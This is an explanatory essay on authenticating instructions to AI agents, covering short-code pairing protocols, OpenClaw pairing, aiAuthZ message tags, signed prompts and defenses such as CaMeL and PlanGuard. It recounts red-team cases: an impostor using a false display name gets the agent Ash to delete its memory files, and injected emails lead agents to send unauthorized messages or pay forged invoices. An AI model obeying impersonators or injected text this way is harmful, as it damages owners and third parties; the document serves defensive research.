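The protocol of Naor and colleagues doesn't use a commitment. The phone sends the instruction with a random number, and the gateway replies with a random key that selects a hash function. Both sides use the number and the key to compute a short fingerprint of the instruction. They then swap roles and hash the fingerprint again, repeating this until the result is short enough for a person to transfer. The protocol only requires evaluating polynomials, which low-power devices can handle.

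Mashatan and Stinson chose better parameters for the three-step version. A 48-bit code limits the attacker to one chance in four million for instructions of up to 147,456 bits, or about 18 kilobytes. The original formulas would require 60 bits. Their analysis covers attacks within a single session, so it doesn't give the risk for a channel in daily use.

Whether an owner needs the longer code depends on whether *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but cannot feasibly reverse. If they exist, log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) bits are enough against attackers with realistic computers. Naor and colleagues prove that if they don't exist, even those attackers can defeat any code appreciably shorter than 2 log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) bits. At the time of their paper, the known construction that assumed only one-way functions was too slow to be practical, so efficient versions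 rely on stronger assumptions, such as treating a hash as a random function.

Ordinary encryption and digital signatures also depend on one-way functions. If one-way functions did not exist, an attacker could probably break into the owner's bank connection without needing the confirmation code. The shorter code is therefore a sensible choice for an agent.

### Repeated use

The limit of 2<sup>−*k*</sup> applies to a single run with the phone and a single run with the gateway, but an owner will use a confirmation channel repeatedly. The weak authenticated channel identifies the phone but not the run that a code belongs to, and Vaudenay describes three ways to exploit this.

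An attacker can pose as the gateway, complete a run with the phone, and intercept the code and hold it back. The attacker then poses as the phone and starts one run after another with the gateway until the gateway's random string happens to make the held code correct. This takes about 2<sup>*k*</sup> runs, nearly all of which fail at the gateway, where someone may notice.

Collecting codes attracts less attention. The attacker records the phone's codes over many runs until they have nearly all 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible values. The attacker then needs only one run with the gateway, because they can replay whichever code fits.

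An attacker can succeed much faster by combining the two methods. With 20-bit codes, an attacker who has recorded 1,024 codes and can start 1,024 runs with the gateway has about a million pairs that could match. At least one pair will match about 63% of the time. This is another birthday attack, and for *k*-bit codes it needs only about 2<sup>*k*/2</sup> runs on each side.

Vaudenay also proves that no attack can do much better. If the attacker can use *Q<sub>A</sub>* runs of the phone and *Q<sub>B</sub>* runs of the gateway, the chance of success is at most about *Q<sub>A</sub>* × *Q<sub>B</sub>* × 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. The proof converts an attacker who uses many runs into one who uses a single run on each side. The new attacker picks one phone run and one gateway run at random, carries those out, and simulates the others. A successful forgery involves one particular pair of runs, and the new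 attacker picks that pair with probability 1/(*Q<sub>A</sub>* × *Q<sub>B</sub>*). A single-run attacker succeeds with probability at most about 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, so the original attacker's chance is at most about *Q<sub>A</sub>* × *Q<sub>B</sub>* times that.

To find a code length, a designer estimates the number of pairs, chooses an acceptable risk and solves for *k*. Vaudenay works through three cases. The larger two assume a network of about a million devices (2<sup>20</sup>), each limited to about a thousand runs (2<sup>10</sup>).

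| What the code has to protect | Pairs of runs | Accepted risk | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two devices, with three tries each | 9 | 3 in 10,000 | 15 bits, or 5 digits |
| One chosen recipient in the network | 2<sup>40</sup> | About 1 in 1,000 | 50 bits, or 5 short words |
| Every recipient in the network | 2<sup>58</sup> | About 1 in 1,000 | 68 bits |

The 15-bit case is as secure as a bank card at a cash machine, where a thief gets three guesses at a four-digit PIN. A confirmation code needs a fifth digit because an attacker can read the code and use it in a different run.

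The two longer codes account for attacks that draw on runs from all over the network. A gateway that accepts codes from only one owner's phone involves far fewer pairs. But a company that runs gateways for a million owners might care about the chance of a forgery against any of them, which is closer to the 68-bit case.

More recent research has made the protocol easier to repeat without shortening the code. Vaudenay's version takes three messages before the code, the minimum when the two sides take turns. *Security without Trusted Third Parties* (Gu, Jarecki and colleagues, 2025, presented at Asiacrypt) describes a version with two rounds, with both sides sending at once in each round. It uses verifiable random functions. The holder of a secret key can compute such a function and prove the result is correct, but the outputs are unpredictable to anyone without the key.

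In the first round, the two sides exchange the public keys for these functions, which they can reuse in later runs. An owner's phone and gateway could therefore exchange keys once, and each confirmation would then need only one round and a short code. Gu and colleagues give 20 bits as an example length for the code. The keys can have the same form as those in X3DH, the key exchange behind Signal and WhatsApp. Adding the code to X3DH protects a conversation even if an attacker has compromised the messaging company's key server.

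X3DH is deniable, meaning that a record of the exchange does not prove to outsiders that two people set up a connection. Jarecki, Nazarian and Rai (2026), in *X3DH with Deniable Authentication without Trusted Third Parties*, point out that the 2025 version loses this property because its random functions act as signatures. In their alternative, only the intended recipient can verify the function's output, which almost preserves deniability. Deniability matters more to people exchanging private messages than to a firm approving payments, which may want proof of who approved what.

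### A year of agent confirmations

Suppose an owner confirms 50 actions a day for a year, making 18,250 runs. If an attacker interferes once with each run and cannot use a code outside its own run, the risks add up. With a 20-bit code, the total risk for the year is at most 18,250 ÷ 2<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.7%.

If the attacker can combine runs freely, there are 18,250 × 18,250 pairs, or about 333 million. That is more than 300 times the number of possible codes, so Vaudenay's bound exceeds 100% and provides no guarantee. Holding the year's risk to 2<sup>−10</sup>, about one in a thousand, would take a 39-bit code, so the owner would have to type 12 digits or four short words 50 times a day. If the gateway keeps the runs separate, a 25-bit code, or eight digits, is enough for the same risk.

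Expiry times and a limit of one open request keep the runs separate, as long as the codes expire along with the requests. If the gateway closed old requests but accepted an old code for a new request, an attacker with a collection of codes could still exploit it. The phone can prevent this by numbering its requests, never reusing a number, and sending the number with the code over the authenticated channel. The gateway keeps only one request open, allows one attempt per number, and closes the request after a wrong code or five minutes, whichever comes first.

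A code the attacker holds back is now useful only for the request whose number it carries, and the gateway will not open that request again. A collection of old codes is useless for the same reason. Only 18,250 of the 333 million pairs can lead to a forgery, because both runs must have the same number. Vaudenay's proof still works, except that the single-run attacker has to guess among those 18,250 pairs.

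Developers will find few examples to copy. Beskorovajnov and Müller-Quade (2025), in *How to kickstart Secure Message Transfer with Short Authentication Strings*, surveyed popular file-transfer tools and found none that used a short code bound to a single session. Some did not authenticate the connection, and others used a longer password that also connected the two devices. Beskorovajnov and Müller-Quade prove that in their own protocols a *t*-bit code leaves a risk of 2<sup>−*t*</sup>, and that this figure still holds when the protocol is part of a larger system, such as a gateway running other protocols at the same time.

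The 1.7% figure also depends on the number of requests, which a hijacked agent may be able to increase. If it could trigger 1,000 confirmations a day, the maximum risk with a 20-bit code would rise to about 35% over a year. A daily limit on requests therefore reduces this risk and spares the owner from answering so many.

In another respect, 1.7% is very pessimistic. It applies only if the attacker interferes with all 18,250 runs and nobody responds, even though almost every attempt blocks a genuine confirmation. A gateway could suspend approvals after ten failures and require the owner to investigate. Until then, the attacker's total chance of success against a 20-bit code would be about one in 100,000.

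The gateway has to count both wrong codes and expired requests as failures, because in Vaudenay's protocol the attacker learns whether the codes will match before delivering the phone's code, and can let the request expire if they won't. Some genuine requests will also expire because the owner was busy, and people sometimes mistype codes, so a limit of ten failures may be too strict for a busy owner. Even a limit of a hundred would give the attacker only about a one in 10,000 chance of success.

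Vaudenay's worked examples allow each device about 1,000 runs of the protocol, which an owner confirming 50 actions a day would use up in three weeks. Vaudenay did not expect devices to need even that many, because two devices can use a short code once to authenticate a public key, and then use the key to authenticate everything that follows.

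## Pairing once and then signing every instruction

An owner could pair a phone with an agent's gateway once, using a short code. The phone would then sign each instruction the owner sent, with no further codes to compare or type.

If the phone shares a secret key with the gateway, it can attach a *message authentication code* (MAC) to each instruction. This is a tag computed from the key and the text, which the gateway recomputes and compares. Alternatively, the phone can keep a private key and give the gateway the matching public key. It then attaches a digital signature, which the gateway can check but not produce.

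A typical MAC is 256 bits long, which is too long to type comfortably, but software attaches and checks it automatically. An attacker has no realistic chance of guessing one, so the risk no longer builds up with use, as it does when the owner types a short code for every confirmation. If the owner uses a 20-bit code only for pairing, an attacker has about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. But a successful attack on the pairing is more useful to the attacker, because it yields a key that the gateway accepts until someone removes it.

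A signature shows only that a message came from a device with the right key. If the key sits on a computer that the agent controls, a hijacked agent can sign its own instructions. The key therefore belongs on the phone or a hardware token.

### Display names and impostors

Many agents take messages from email, group chats or other agents without any such key. They see a name next to each message, and senders can often choose their own names.

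In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat apps, memory files and tools. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

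One of the agents, Ash, belonged to Chris. A researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused and referred the researcher to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that the account's user ID, which doesn't change with the display name, was still the researcher's, and refused again.

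The attack worked when the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier exchange in that channel and accepted the researcher as Chris, mainly because of the name and the tone of the messages. It then deleted the files containing its memory, tool settings and records of past interactions on the researcher's instructions. The researcher also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access.

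Several people had failed to impersonate an owner before this attempt succeeded. Once the method was known, it was easy to reuse. A researcher posing as Chris later falsely told Ash that a named person was threatening others, and asked it to warn everyone. Within minutes, participants in the study were asking about Ash's urgent email.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's instructions. This would have helped Ash, but the model would still have to compare IDs every time, and other platforms may not offer a stable ID.

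Some attacks on the agents failed. One agent rejected more than 14 variations of a message containing made-up administrator tags. A researcher emailed two others, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner, Andy, and that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents correctly refused to cooperate.

However, their checking was poor. They asked the Discord account whether it still belonged to Andy and accepted the reply "I am still me, your creator", which an impostor would have given too. The two agents also treated each other's agreement as evidence, although both relied on the same account.

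If the email had been true, the real Andy would have had no way to prove it. The researcher offered a photograph and answers to personal questions, but Doug objected that accepting these would let the sender decide what counted as proof. The objection was reasonable, but refusing on those grounds would also have kept out a genuine owner who had lost access. With a paired key, neither claimant can choose the test during the dispute. The owner still needs a way to recover from losing the key and should set it up beforehand, perhaps by pairing a second device.

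### Pairing in OpenClaw

OpenClaw has a pairing step that could have kept an unknown account from reaching Ash. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, when a stranger sends the agent a direct message, the program replies with an eight-character code and does not process the message. The owner can approve the sender in a control panel or by typing a command that includes the code. Codes expire after an hour, and no more than three requests can be pending on one chat account. Most chat services connected to OpenClaw use pairing by default, though OpenClaw's *Security* notes that a few workplace services trust every member of the workspace.

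The codes omit 0, O, 1 and I, which people confuse. If they use all the other capital letters and digits, each character has 32 possible values and the code is 40 bits long. But the length hardly matters, because the program sends a valid code to anyone who writes to it. The code is useful if a colleague reads it to the owner over the phone, since the owner then knows which request is the colleague's. The control panel also shows the sender's ID and other details next to an approval button, and an owner who clicks it because the name looks familiar is making the same mistake as Ash.

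The first approval can grant more access than later ones. If an installation has no owner yet, approving a sender from the command line automatically makes that sender the owner, who can change the configuration and approve commands. In the control panel, making the sender the owner is a separate choice. Later approvals only allow someone to send direct messages, but OpenClaw warns that any permitted sender can get the agent to use its tools, within the limits of its policy. It recommends separate installations for people who don't trust each other.

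After approving a sender, OpenClaw stores their account ID but no key for them, and it relies on the chat service to identify the author of each later message. Anyone who takes over the account gets the same access. Relying on the chat service may be good enough for one person using a well-protected account.

Program code can also check the wrong thing. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes a flaw in which OpenClaw's list of permitted Slack users could match display names. Someone could therefore change their display name and get access meant for someone else, much as the false Chris did. Version 2026.5.3 fixed the check, and an update like this applies to every conversation, whereas Ash's check worked in one channel and failed in the next.

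OpenClaw's method for adding a phone is closer to device pairing. The owner creates a setup code, which the phone scans. The code contains the gateway's address and a token that works once and expires after ten minutes. The gateway then gives the phone longer-lasting tokens, limited to the role the owner approved.

Unlike a Bluetooth code, the setup code has to stay secret, and OpenClaw tells users to treat it like a password. The owner can also request one through Telegram, where someone else who can read the chat might use it first. By default, a phone that pairs over a secure connection gets administrator rights, including the right to approve actions, so a stolen setup code could give an attacker those rights.

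### How aiAuthZ signs messages

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that authenticates every message instead of relying on the chat service. Each user has a secret key, and the user's software computes a tag over five fields:

*tag* = HMAC<sub>*K*</sub>(*user*, *session*, SHA-256(*message*), *nonce*, *time*)

HMAC is a standard way to build a MAC from a hash function, here SHA-256. *K* is the user's key, and the nonce is a random number that the software uses only once. Kodathala calls the tag a signature, although the gateway holds the same key. Ordinary email and chat apps don't produce these tags, so the owner has to send instructions through software that does.

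When a message arrives, the gateway makes three checks:

1. The time must fall within a window, which is 300 seconds by default.
2. The tag must match the one that the gateway computes itself.
3. The gateway must not have seen the nonce before.

These fields supply much of what Vaudenay's weak authenticated channel lacks. The session ID identifies the conversation a message belongs to, and the hash ties the tag to the exact wording. The gateway stores the nonce, so an attacker who records a message cannot deliver it twice. An attacker can still intercept a message and deliver it late, but only by about five minutes.

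The gateway can also delete old nonces, since any message carrying one would now be too old to pass the first check. If a company runs several copies of the gateway, they must share one record of nonces. Otherwise, an attacker could replay a message to a copy that had not received it.

The gateway then links the message to what the agent does. The first verified message in a session ties the session to its sender, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else. Each new verified message becomes the active one for a limited time, and the agent's software has to include that message's ID with every tool call. The gateway looks up who sent the message and applies that person's permissions. These specify which tools the person may use, how often, and with which files, web addresses and recipients. The permissions are stored on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials.

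Under this system, the false Chris could still have opened private channels, but without Chris's key they could only have signed as themselves. The gateway would then have refused to delete the files, whatever name appeared on the screen. The message ID shows who the agent is working for but not what that person asked for, so an attacker can still exploit the owner's permissions through an email that the agent reads during the owner's session.

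Kodathala assumes that each user has already received their key safely by some other route. Pairing can provide that route. The phone and the gateway run a Diffie–Hellman exchange, the owner compares a short code, and both devices derive the HMAC key from the shared secret from the exchange.

Because the gateway also has the key, it could forge messages from the owner. Its log would therefore not prove to a bank or a court that the owner had asked for a payment. Digital signatures would provide that proof, but they would make key management more complicated and checks slightly slower.

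### Test results for aiAuthZ

Kodathala first tested 15 models without the gateway, using eight attack scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*. Each model faced each scenario five times, with different settings for the randomness of its output, and failed the scenario if it attempted the dangerous tool call even once. Of the 14 models that completed all eight scenarios, Fable 5 refused every attack, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused only three. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, refused four. The fifteenth model, Qwen3 Max, refused one of the four scenarios it completed.

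With the gateway in place, none of the attacks succeeded, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. Kodathala had registered the caller as someone other than the owner, and every scenario needed a tool that the rules reserved for owners. Kodathala acknowledges that the attacks were therefore bound to be blocked, and stresses instead that the outcome was the same for every model. The experiment tested only the rules, because the set-up had already fixed the caller's identity.

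A comparison on nine incident cases is more informative about identity. The full gateway blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the arguments of each tool call blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the owner also needed, such as the command line. A gateway that cannot distinguish the impostor from the owner has to allow or forbid the tool for both. A third version, which passed along delegated permissions but had no rules about arguments, blocked none, though such a system would normally work alongside a policy engine. Kodathala rebuilt the two reduced versions from the logic of other systems and did not run the originals.

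Kodathala also used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in an agent's simulated tasks. On its banking tasks, the gateway blocked seven tool calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. It blocked them because of a list of known payees. The signatures contributed nothing, since the agent was working for the genuine user throughout. By the benchmark's measure, no attack succeeded even without a defense.

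The list also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, so the share of tasks the models completed when nobody was attacking fell from 100% to 80%. The owner of the small firm would have the same problem with every new supplier.

All of these samples are small. The banking test used two models and 20 combinations of task and injection per condition. Kodathala alone designed the gateway and evaluated it. The attacks were also fixed in advance, which was a serious weakness in tests of defenses inside the model. It matters less here because rewording an email does not change whether a tag is valid.

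Installation mistakes are probably a bigger risk. In trials with two agent programs, Kodathala left their built-in tools for commands, files and web access switched on. The model used those tools and never contacted the gateway. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep passwords and other credentials on the gateway, which adds them to a call only after authorizing it. An agent that bypasses the gateway then has no credentials to use.

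### Signed prompts that record their origin

An agent may break its owner's request into narrower prompts and hand some of them to other agents, which then need a way to check where their instructions came from.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose signing every prompt along with a record of its origin. Each prompt contains its text, an ID, a policy and the signature of the *parent* prompt that led to it. It also carries the text and signature of the *root* prompt, which is the user's original request. The policy lists what the prompt allows, *A*, and what it denies, *D*. A new prompt inherits both:

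*A*<sub>child</sub> = *A*<sub>parent</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>tool</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>organisation</sub>

*D*<sub>child</sub> = *D*<sub>parent</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>tool</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>organisation</sub>

A new prompt may do something only if its parent prompt, the tool and the organisation all allow it. Permissions can therefore shrink from one prompt to the next but never grow. Before a tool runs, program code checks the signature and the policy, and refuses the call if either check fails.

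Suppose the request to summarise the morning's email comes with permission only to read mail. A hostile email might lead the model to write a prompt about paying an invoice. That prompt inherits permission only to read mail, so the payment fails. This works only if the original policy is narrow, and an owner who wants the agent to pay invoices has to allow payments. Rajagopalan and Rao consider writing good policies the biggest limitation of their approach.

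With "authenticated prompts," the agent's software signs every prompt, including the root, with the agent's own key. A valid signature on the root therefore shows only that the software recorded the text as the user's request. The evidence that the user wrote it comes from the login system that identified them. If the owner's paired phone signed the root prompt instead, the chain of signatures would start with evidence from the owner.

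Rajagopalan and Rao also describe an optional check in which a language model scores how far a prompt has drifted from the original request. They treat this score as advisory, which is sensible because an attacker may find wording that the model misjudges. They report detecting 100% of attacks in six categories with no false alarms, but withhold the full details of the evaluation. The rule that permissions never grow follows from the set operations and does not depend on those results.

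### Hash tags in the model's text

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) places the authentication inside the text that the model reads. The framework wraps the user's request in tags that name its source and include a short hash, such as 7c3d0c6d, and wraps the results of tool calls in similar tags.

Program code can check the hash before the model sees the text and reject a message that someone has altered. This protects against an attacker only if the hash includes a secret key, because otherwise the attacker can calculate a valid hash for any message. With a key, the hash works like a message authentication code (MAC), although eight hexadecimal characters amount to only 32 bits.

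Once the text reaches the model, the tags are tokens like any others. The prompt also includes instructions to treat tagged content as untrusted and not to follow orders from tools. In one of the framework's illustrations, an email contains an instruction to forward messages to an attacker. The model notices it and leaves the email out of its summary, but another model might forward the messages. Neelou and colleagues accept that models may interpret the rules differently and that small models may not reason well enough to apply them. They report no test results.

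A2AS takes this approach to avoid outside components and the delays they cause. It does include one control that code enforces, a certificate listing the tools and files an agent may use. But its tags are no substitute for a check by code, because the model decides whom to believe and an attacker's words can influence that decision. If code verifies a MAC instead, an attacker who controls every word the model reads still cannot produce a valid tag without the key.

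### Developers' rules for their models

Developers also write rules about whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command", which gives each instruction an authority level that the model uses to resolve conflicts between OpenAI, developers and users. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists the order as platform, developer, user and guideline, with the model ignoring untrusted data by default. Under that ranking, the email with the invoice has no authority, even if it carries the owner's name.

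The ranking relies on other software to label each piece of text correctly. If a chat program passes every participant's messages to the model as user input, the owner and a stranger have the same rank. Shapira and colleagues found a similar weakness in OpenClaw, whose standing instructions identify the owner but give the model no way to verify that a message came from that person.

Approvals that arrive through another agent are even harder to verify. If one agent tells another that Chris has approved a deletion, a cautious model should treat this as a report of an approval and check with Chris. But if it checks by chat message, it has the same problem as Doug and Mira, who could not tell whether the reply came from their owner. A signed approval would show that Chris approved the deletion, provided that program code checked the signature.

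Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and judgment the company wants its Claude models to have, though Anthropic acknowledges that a model's behavior may not always match it. Training models to follow such documents may partly explain why some models refused most of Kodathala's attacks. Such refusals are useful even with a gateway, because a permitted tool can still do harm and the gateway's rules will not catch every case. For a payment, though, the gateway can check a key, so the owner has no reason to rely on the model's judgment about who is asking.

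## Why an authenticated instruction does not stop prompt injection

Suppose the owner of the small firm has paired a phone with the gateway and sends a signed instruction to pay this month's invoices. The gateway verifies the tag and passes the instruction to the agent. One invoice in the mailbox appears to come from a supplier the firm has used for years, but an attacker has replaced the supplier's bank details with their own. The agent pays it, and the firm loses the money even though nobody forged, altered or replayed the owner's instruction.

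Pairing theory only makes a promise about the message. If the owner sends the instruction *m*, the chance that the gateway accepts a different instruction in its place is at most ε. The agent's action depends on more than *m*:

*a* = *f*(*m*, *x*)

An agent's action depends on the authenticated instruction, everything else the agent reads while it works, and the combined behavior of the model and the software around it. Authentication fixes the instruction but does not limit that behavior, so an attacker who writes part of what the agent reads can still turn a good action into a bad one.

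The chance of a harmful action is therefore at most ε + *q*, where *q* is the chance that hostile content misleads an agent working on a genuine instruction. OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol imply a *q* of about 2.87% for a single indirect attack. With a 20-bit code, ε is about one in a million, so doubling the length of the code would only reduce the bound from 2.8701% to 2.8700%.

Kodathala accepts this limit for aiAuthZ, where only the rules on arguments and call rates constrain an injection that uses the owner's own authority.

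### How an agent differs from a paired device

In pairing, the attacker sits on the link between the two devices. In the invoice case, the attacker only has to get a document into the mailbox, perhaps by breaking into the supplier's email account. Commitments, longer codes and expiry times all protect the link between the phone and the gateway, which this attacker doesn't use.

Pairing also depends on the model behind the gateway carrying out the owner's instructions faithfully, and text the model reads can change what it does. If the forged invoice came with a note claiming that the owner had approved the new account, the model might treat the claim as true. The attack also works without the note, because a model that never followed a stranger's orders could still copy the account number from the forged invoice and send the money to the wrong place, as a careful human bookkeeper could.

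A paired device compares two codes and then accepts or rejects, but an agent has to interpret the owner's instruction. It must work out which documents count as this month's invoices, whether a reminder is a second bill, and which account to use if the invoice disagrees with last year's records. The instruction doesn't contain these details, so the agent looks for them in *x*.

Models make mistakes of this kind even when nobody is trying to deceive them. For *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email contained two requests. The agent's owner had authorized one, such as updating a tracker, but not the other, which involved writing to someone outside the organisation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the unauthorized request 6% of the time, GPT-5.4 34% and GPT-5.2 65%. When the owner added that outside communication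 needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A signature on the original instruction would not have achieved this, because it would not have made the instruction more explicit.

Owners often deliberately tell an agent to follow outside text. "Do what this email asks" is a genuine instruction, but most of its content is in somebody else's email. An owner paying invoices wants each supplier to specify the amount and the account, so a forged account number appears where the owner told the agent to look. Nobody can separate the owner's instruction from the outside text and authenticate it alone.

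*IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, distinguishes content supplied for a task from delegated authority to direct it. A company can tell its agent to obey an authenticated permission checker, but a document that merely claims to contain the checker's decision does not have that authority. With invoices, however, the owner has delegated part of the decision to documents whose authors nobody has verified.

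### The argument that agents may always be vulnerable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian doubt that better separation of instructions from data will solve prompt injection. In one of their examples, an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The agent doesn't know whether this approval happened. If a defense makes the agent ignore all such claims, the agent will also ignore the true ones.

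Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in which the norms of a setting determine whether a flow of information is appropriate. Each flow has five parameters: the sender, the receiver, the person the information concerns, the type of information, and the conditions that authorize the flow. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. They argue that an attacker can always supply a false value for some parameter that would make the action appropriate if it were true. Even an agent that gets all five right still has to judge whether the action is legitimate. For example, an email might warn that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave, and the agent often can't check whether this is true.

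The formal version considers two states of the world. In one, the supplier really has changed banks. In the other, an attacker has written an identical email. The agent observes the same thing in both, so it must pay with the same probability *p* in both:

- The chance of paying the attacker is *p*.
- The chance of refusing the genuine supplier is 1 − *p*.

The agent's probabilities of error in the two states add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. An agent that always makes the same choice for the same observation is always wrong in one of the two states. The owner's signed instruction is the same in both, so the agent can't use it to tell them apart.

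The proof is sound but short, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that two such states exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that the theorem doesn't show that they exist in every deployment, and that further verification can remove the ambiguity. If the firm calls the supplier on a number from its old records, it will get a different answer in each state. Their broader claim is that attackers can invent an unlimited range of contexts, while each method of verification covers only some of them. That seems plausible, but they argue for it only informally.

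The theorem also gives no reason to treat the two errors as equally bad. An owner who would rather pay late than pay a thief can set *p* to zero for any invoice with new bank details. This stops the attack and causes few delays, because suppliers rarely change banks. The same policy would make an agent useless for answering ordinary email, where nearly every message contains something the agent can't verify.

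The experiments suggest that current models are easy to deceive with plausible context. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had authorization. Two of Meta's injection detectors, given only the emails and not the user's request, scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. This is a harsh test because whether the claim is false depends on that request.

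They also gave the emails to an assistant whose user had asked only for a summary. Llama 3.3 70B sent an unauthorized reply to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and to 49.8% of those without it. SecAlign, a version of the model trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%, respectively. The false claim made little difference to either model. Both failed mostly by going beyond what the user had asked for.

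False claims worked far more often when an automated attacker could revise them. The revised emails got an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorized email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The best revised emails, unchanged, also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases. The assistant's standing instructions told it to act directly and not to ask the user before sending, so the experiment did not test this kind of confirmation, one of the remedies the theorem allows.

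### Letting only the instruction determine the plan

The best reply to this argument is to change *f*. If a system works out its plan from the authenticated instruction alone, outside text can supply values for the plan but can't add steps to it:

*a* = run(plan(*m*), *x*)

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, does this with two models, an arrangement that Willison proposed in 2023. It works as follows:

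1. A planning model reads the owner's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program for the task.
2. Ordinary code runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an email, a second model reads the email and extracts it. This model has no access to tools.
4. The code labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against a policy and allows or refuses the call.

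*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but cannot create a new one. This property is called control-flow integrity.

CaMeL makes authenticating the instruction much more valuable. If the owner asks for a summary of the morning's email, the program generated from that request contains no payment, and no email can add one, however persuasive it is. But an attacker who could forge the request would control the program, so both an authentic *m* and a defense like CaMeL are needed.

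If the user's instruction is "Pay this month's invoices", the program has to include a payment. It finds the invoices, extracts an account number and an amount from each, and sends the money. If an invoice contains a forged account number, the program passes it to the payment call like any other value and runs as planned, so only the policy check can stop the payment.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, which adds a check of the whole program before any of it runs, give a rule that fits this case:

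**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

**AG** means "at every point on every possible path". A value is tainted if it derives from an untrusted source. The rule therefore forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from an email. This blocks the forged invoice along with all the genuine ones, since their amounts also came from emails.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formal model of such systems, includes a similar example. The program extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email and sends that person a message. Injected text provably cannot change the subject or body of the message, but the address remains untrusted. The proof doesn't determine whether to allow an untrusted address, so someone still has to decide.

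Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, but CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens.

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) applies the same principle but leaves the ordinary agent in place. It adds a separate planner that receives only the user's instruction and the list of tools, and writes a plan of expected calls. Code then checks each of the agent's calls against this plan, allowing exact matches and blocking any tool the plan doesn't include. If the tool is right but the arguments differ, another model checks whether the difference is harmless, such as "last_week" instead of "lastweek".

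Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attacks. They told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output, so that the model's own resistance to injection would not hide PlanGuard's effect. Attack success fell from 72.8% to zero, and PlanGuard wrongly blocked 1.49% of harmless cases. With exact matching alone, attack success was also zero, but the system blocked 27% of harmless cases in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other.

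An attacker can't reach the planner but can influence the judging model, which reads the agent's arguments and reasoning. Gong and Deng reply that an attacker would struggle to fit a persuasive message into a field meant for a date or an ID. That is reasonable, but a forged account number fits its field and needs no persuasive message. They acknowledge that, given the instruction "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can confirm that a payment is expected but has nothing to compare the account or amount with.

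### When agents instruct other agents

Isolation can also fail when one agent's data becomes another's instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. They then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The coordinating agent never exposed the database to its planner, but it put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

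A signature on the request would have been valid, since the coordinating agent did send it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had switched off CaMeL's data policies, which might have blocked the email. Their remedy passes instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving planner sees only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent individually, and 0% with the separate data path.

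### Tasks in which outside text must drive the action

The AgentDojo benchmark suits systems that plan in advance. In one task, the agent has to pay a bill in a named file. A planner can predict, without opening the file, that the agent will need to read it and then send the money. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan along the way.

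In one set of 60 tasks, each task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page asking the customer to log in first. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models tested, while undefended agents completed 53% with GPT-4o and 60% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DRIFT, which also plans in advance but can approve changes to the plan later, completed 30% to 37% with the three commercial models. CaMeL let no attacks through, but an agent that completes no tasks gives attackers little to exploit.

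Li and colleagues chose old models because newer ones have probably been trained on the standard attacks. But even a better planner could not write down steps that appear only in an email it cannot read. The agents also kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. As in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, the agents therefore had to work without the user's help.

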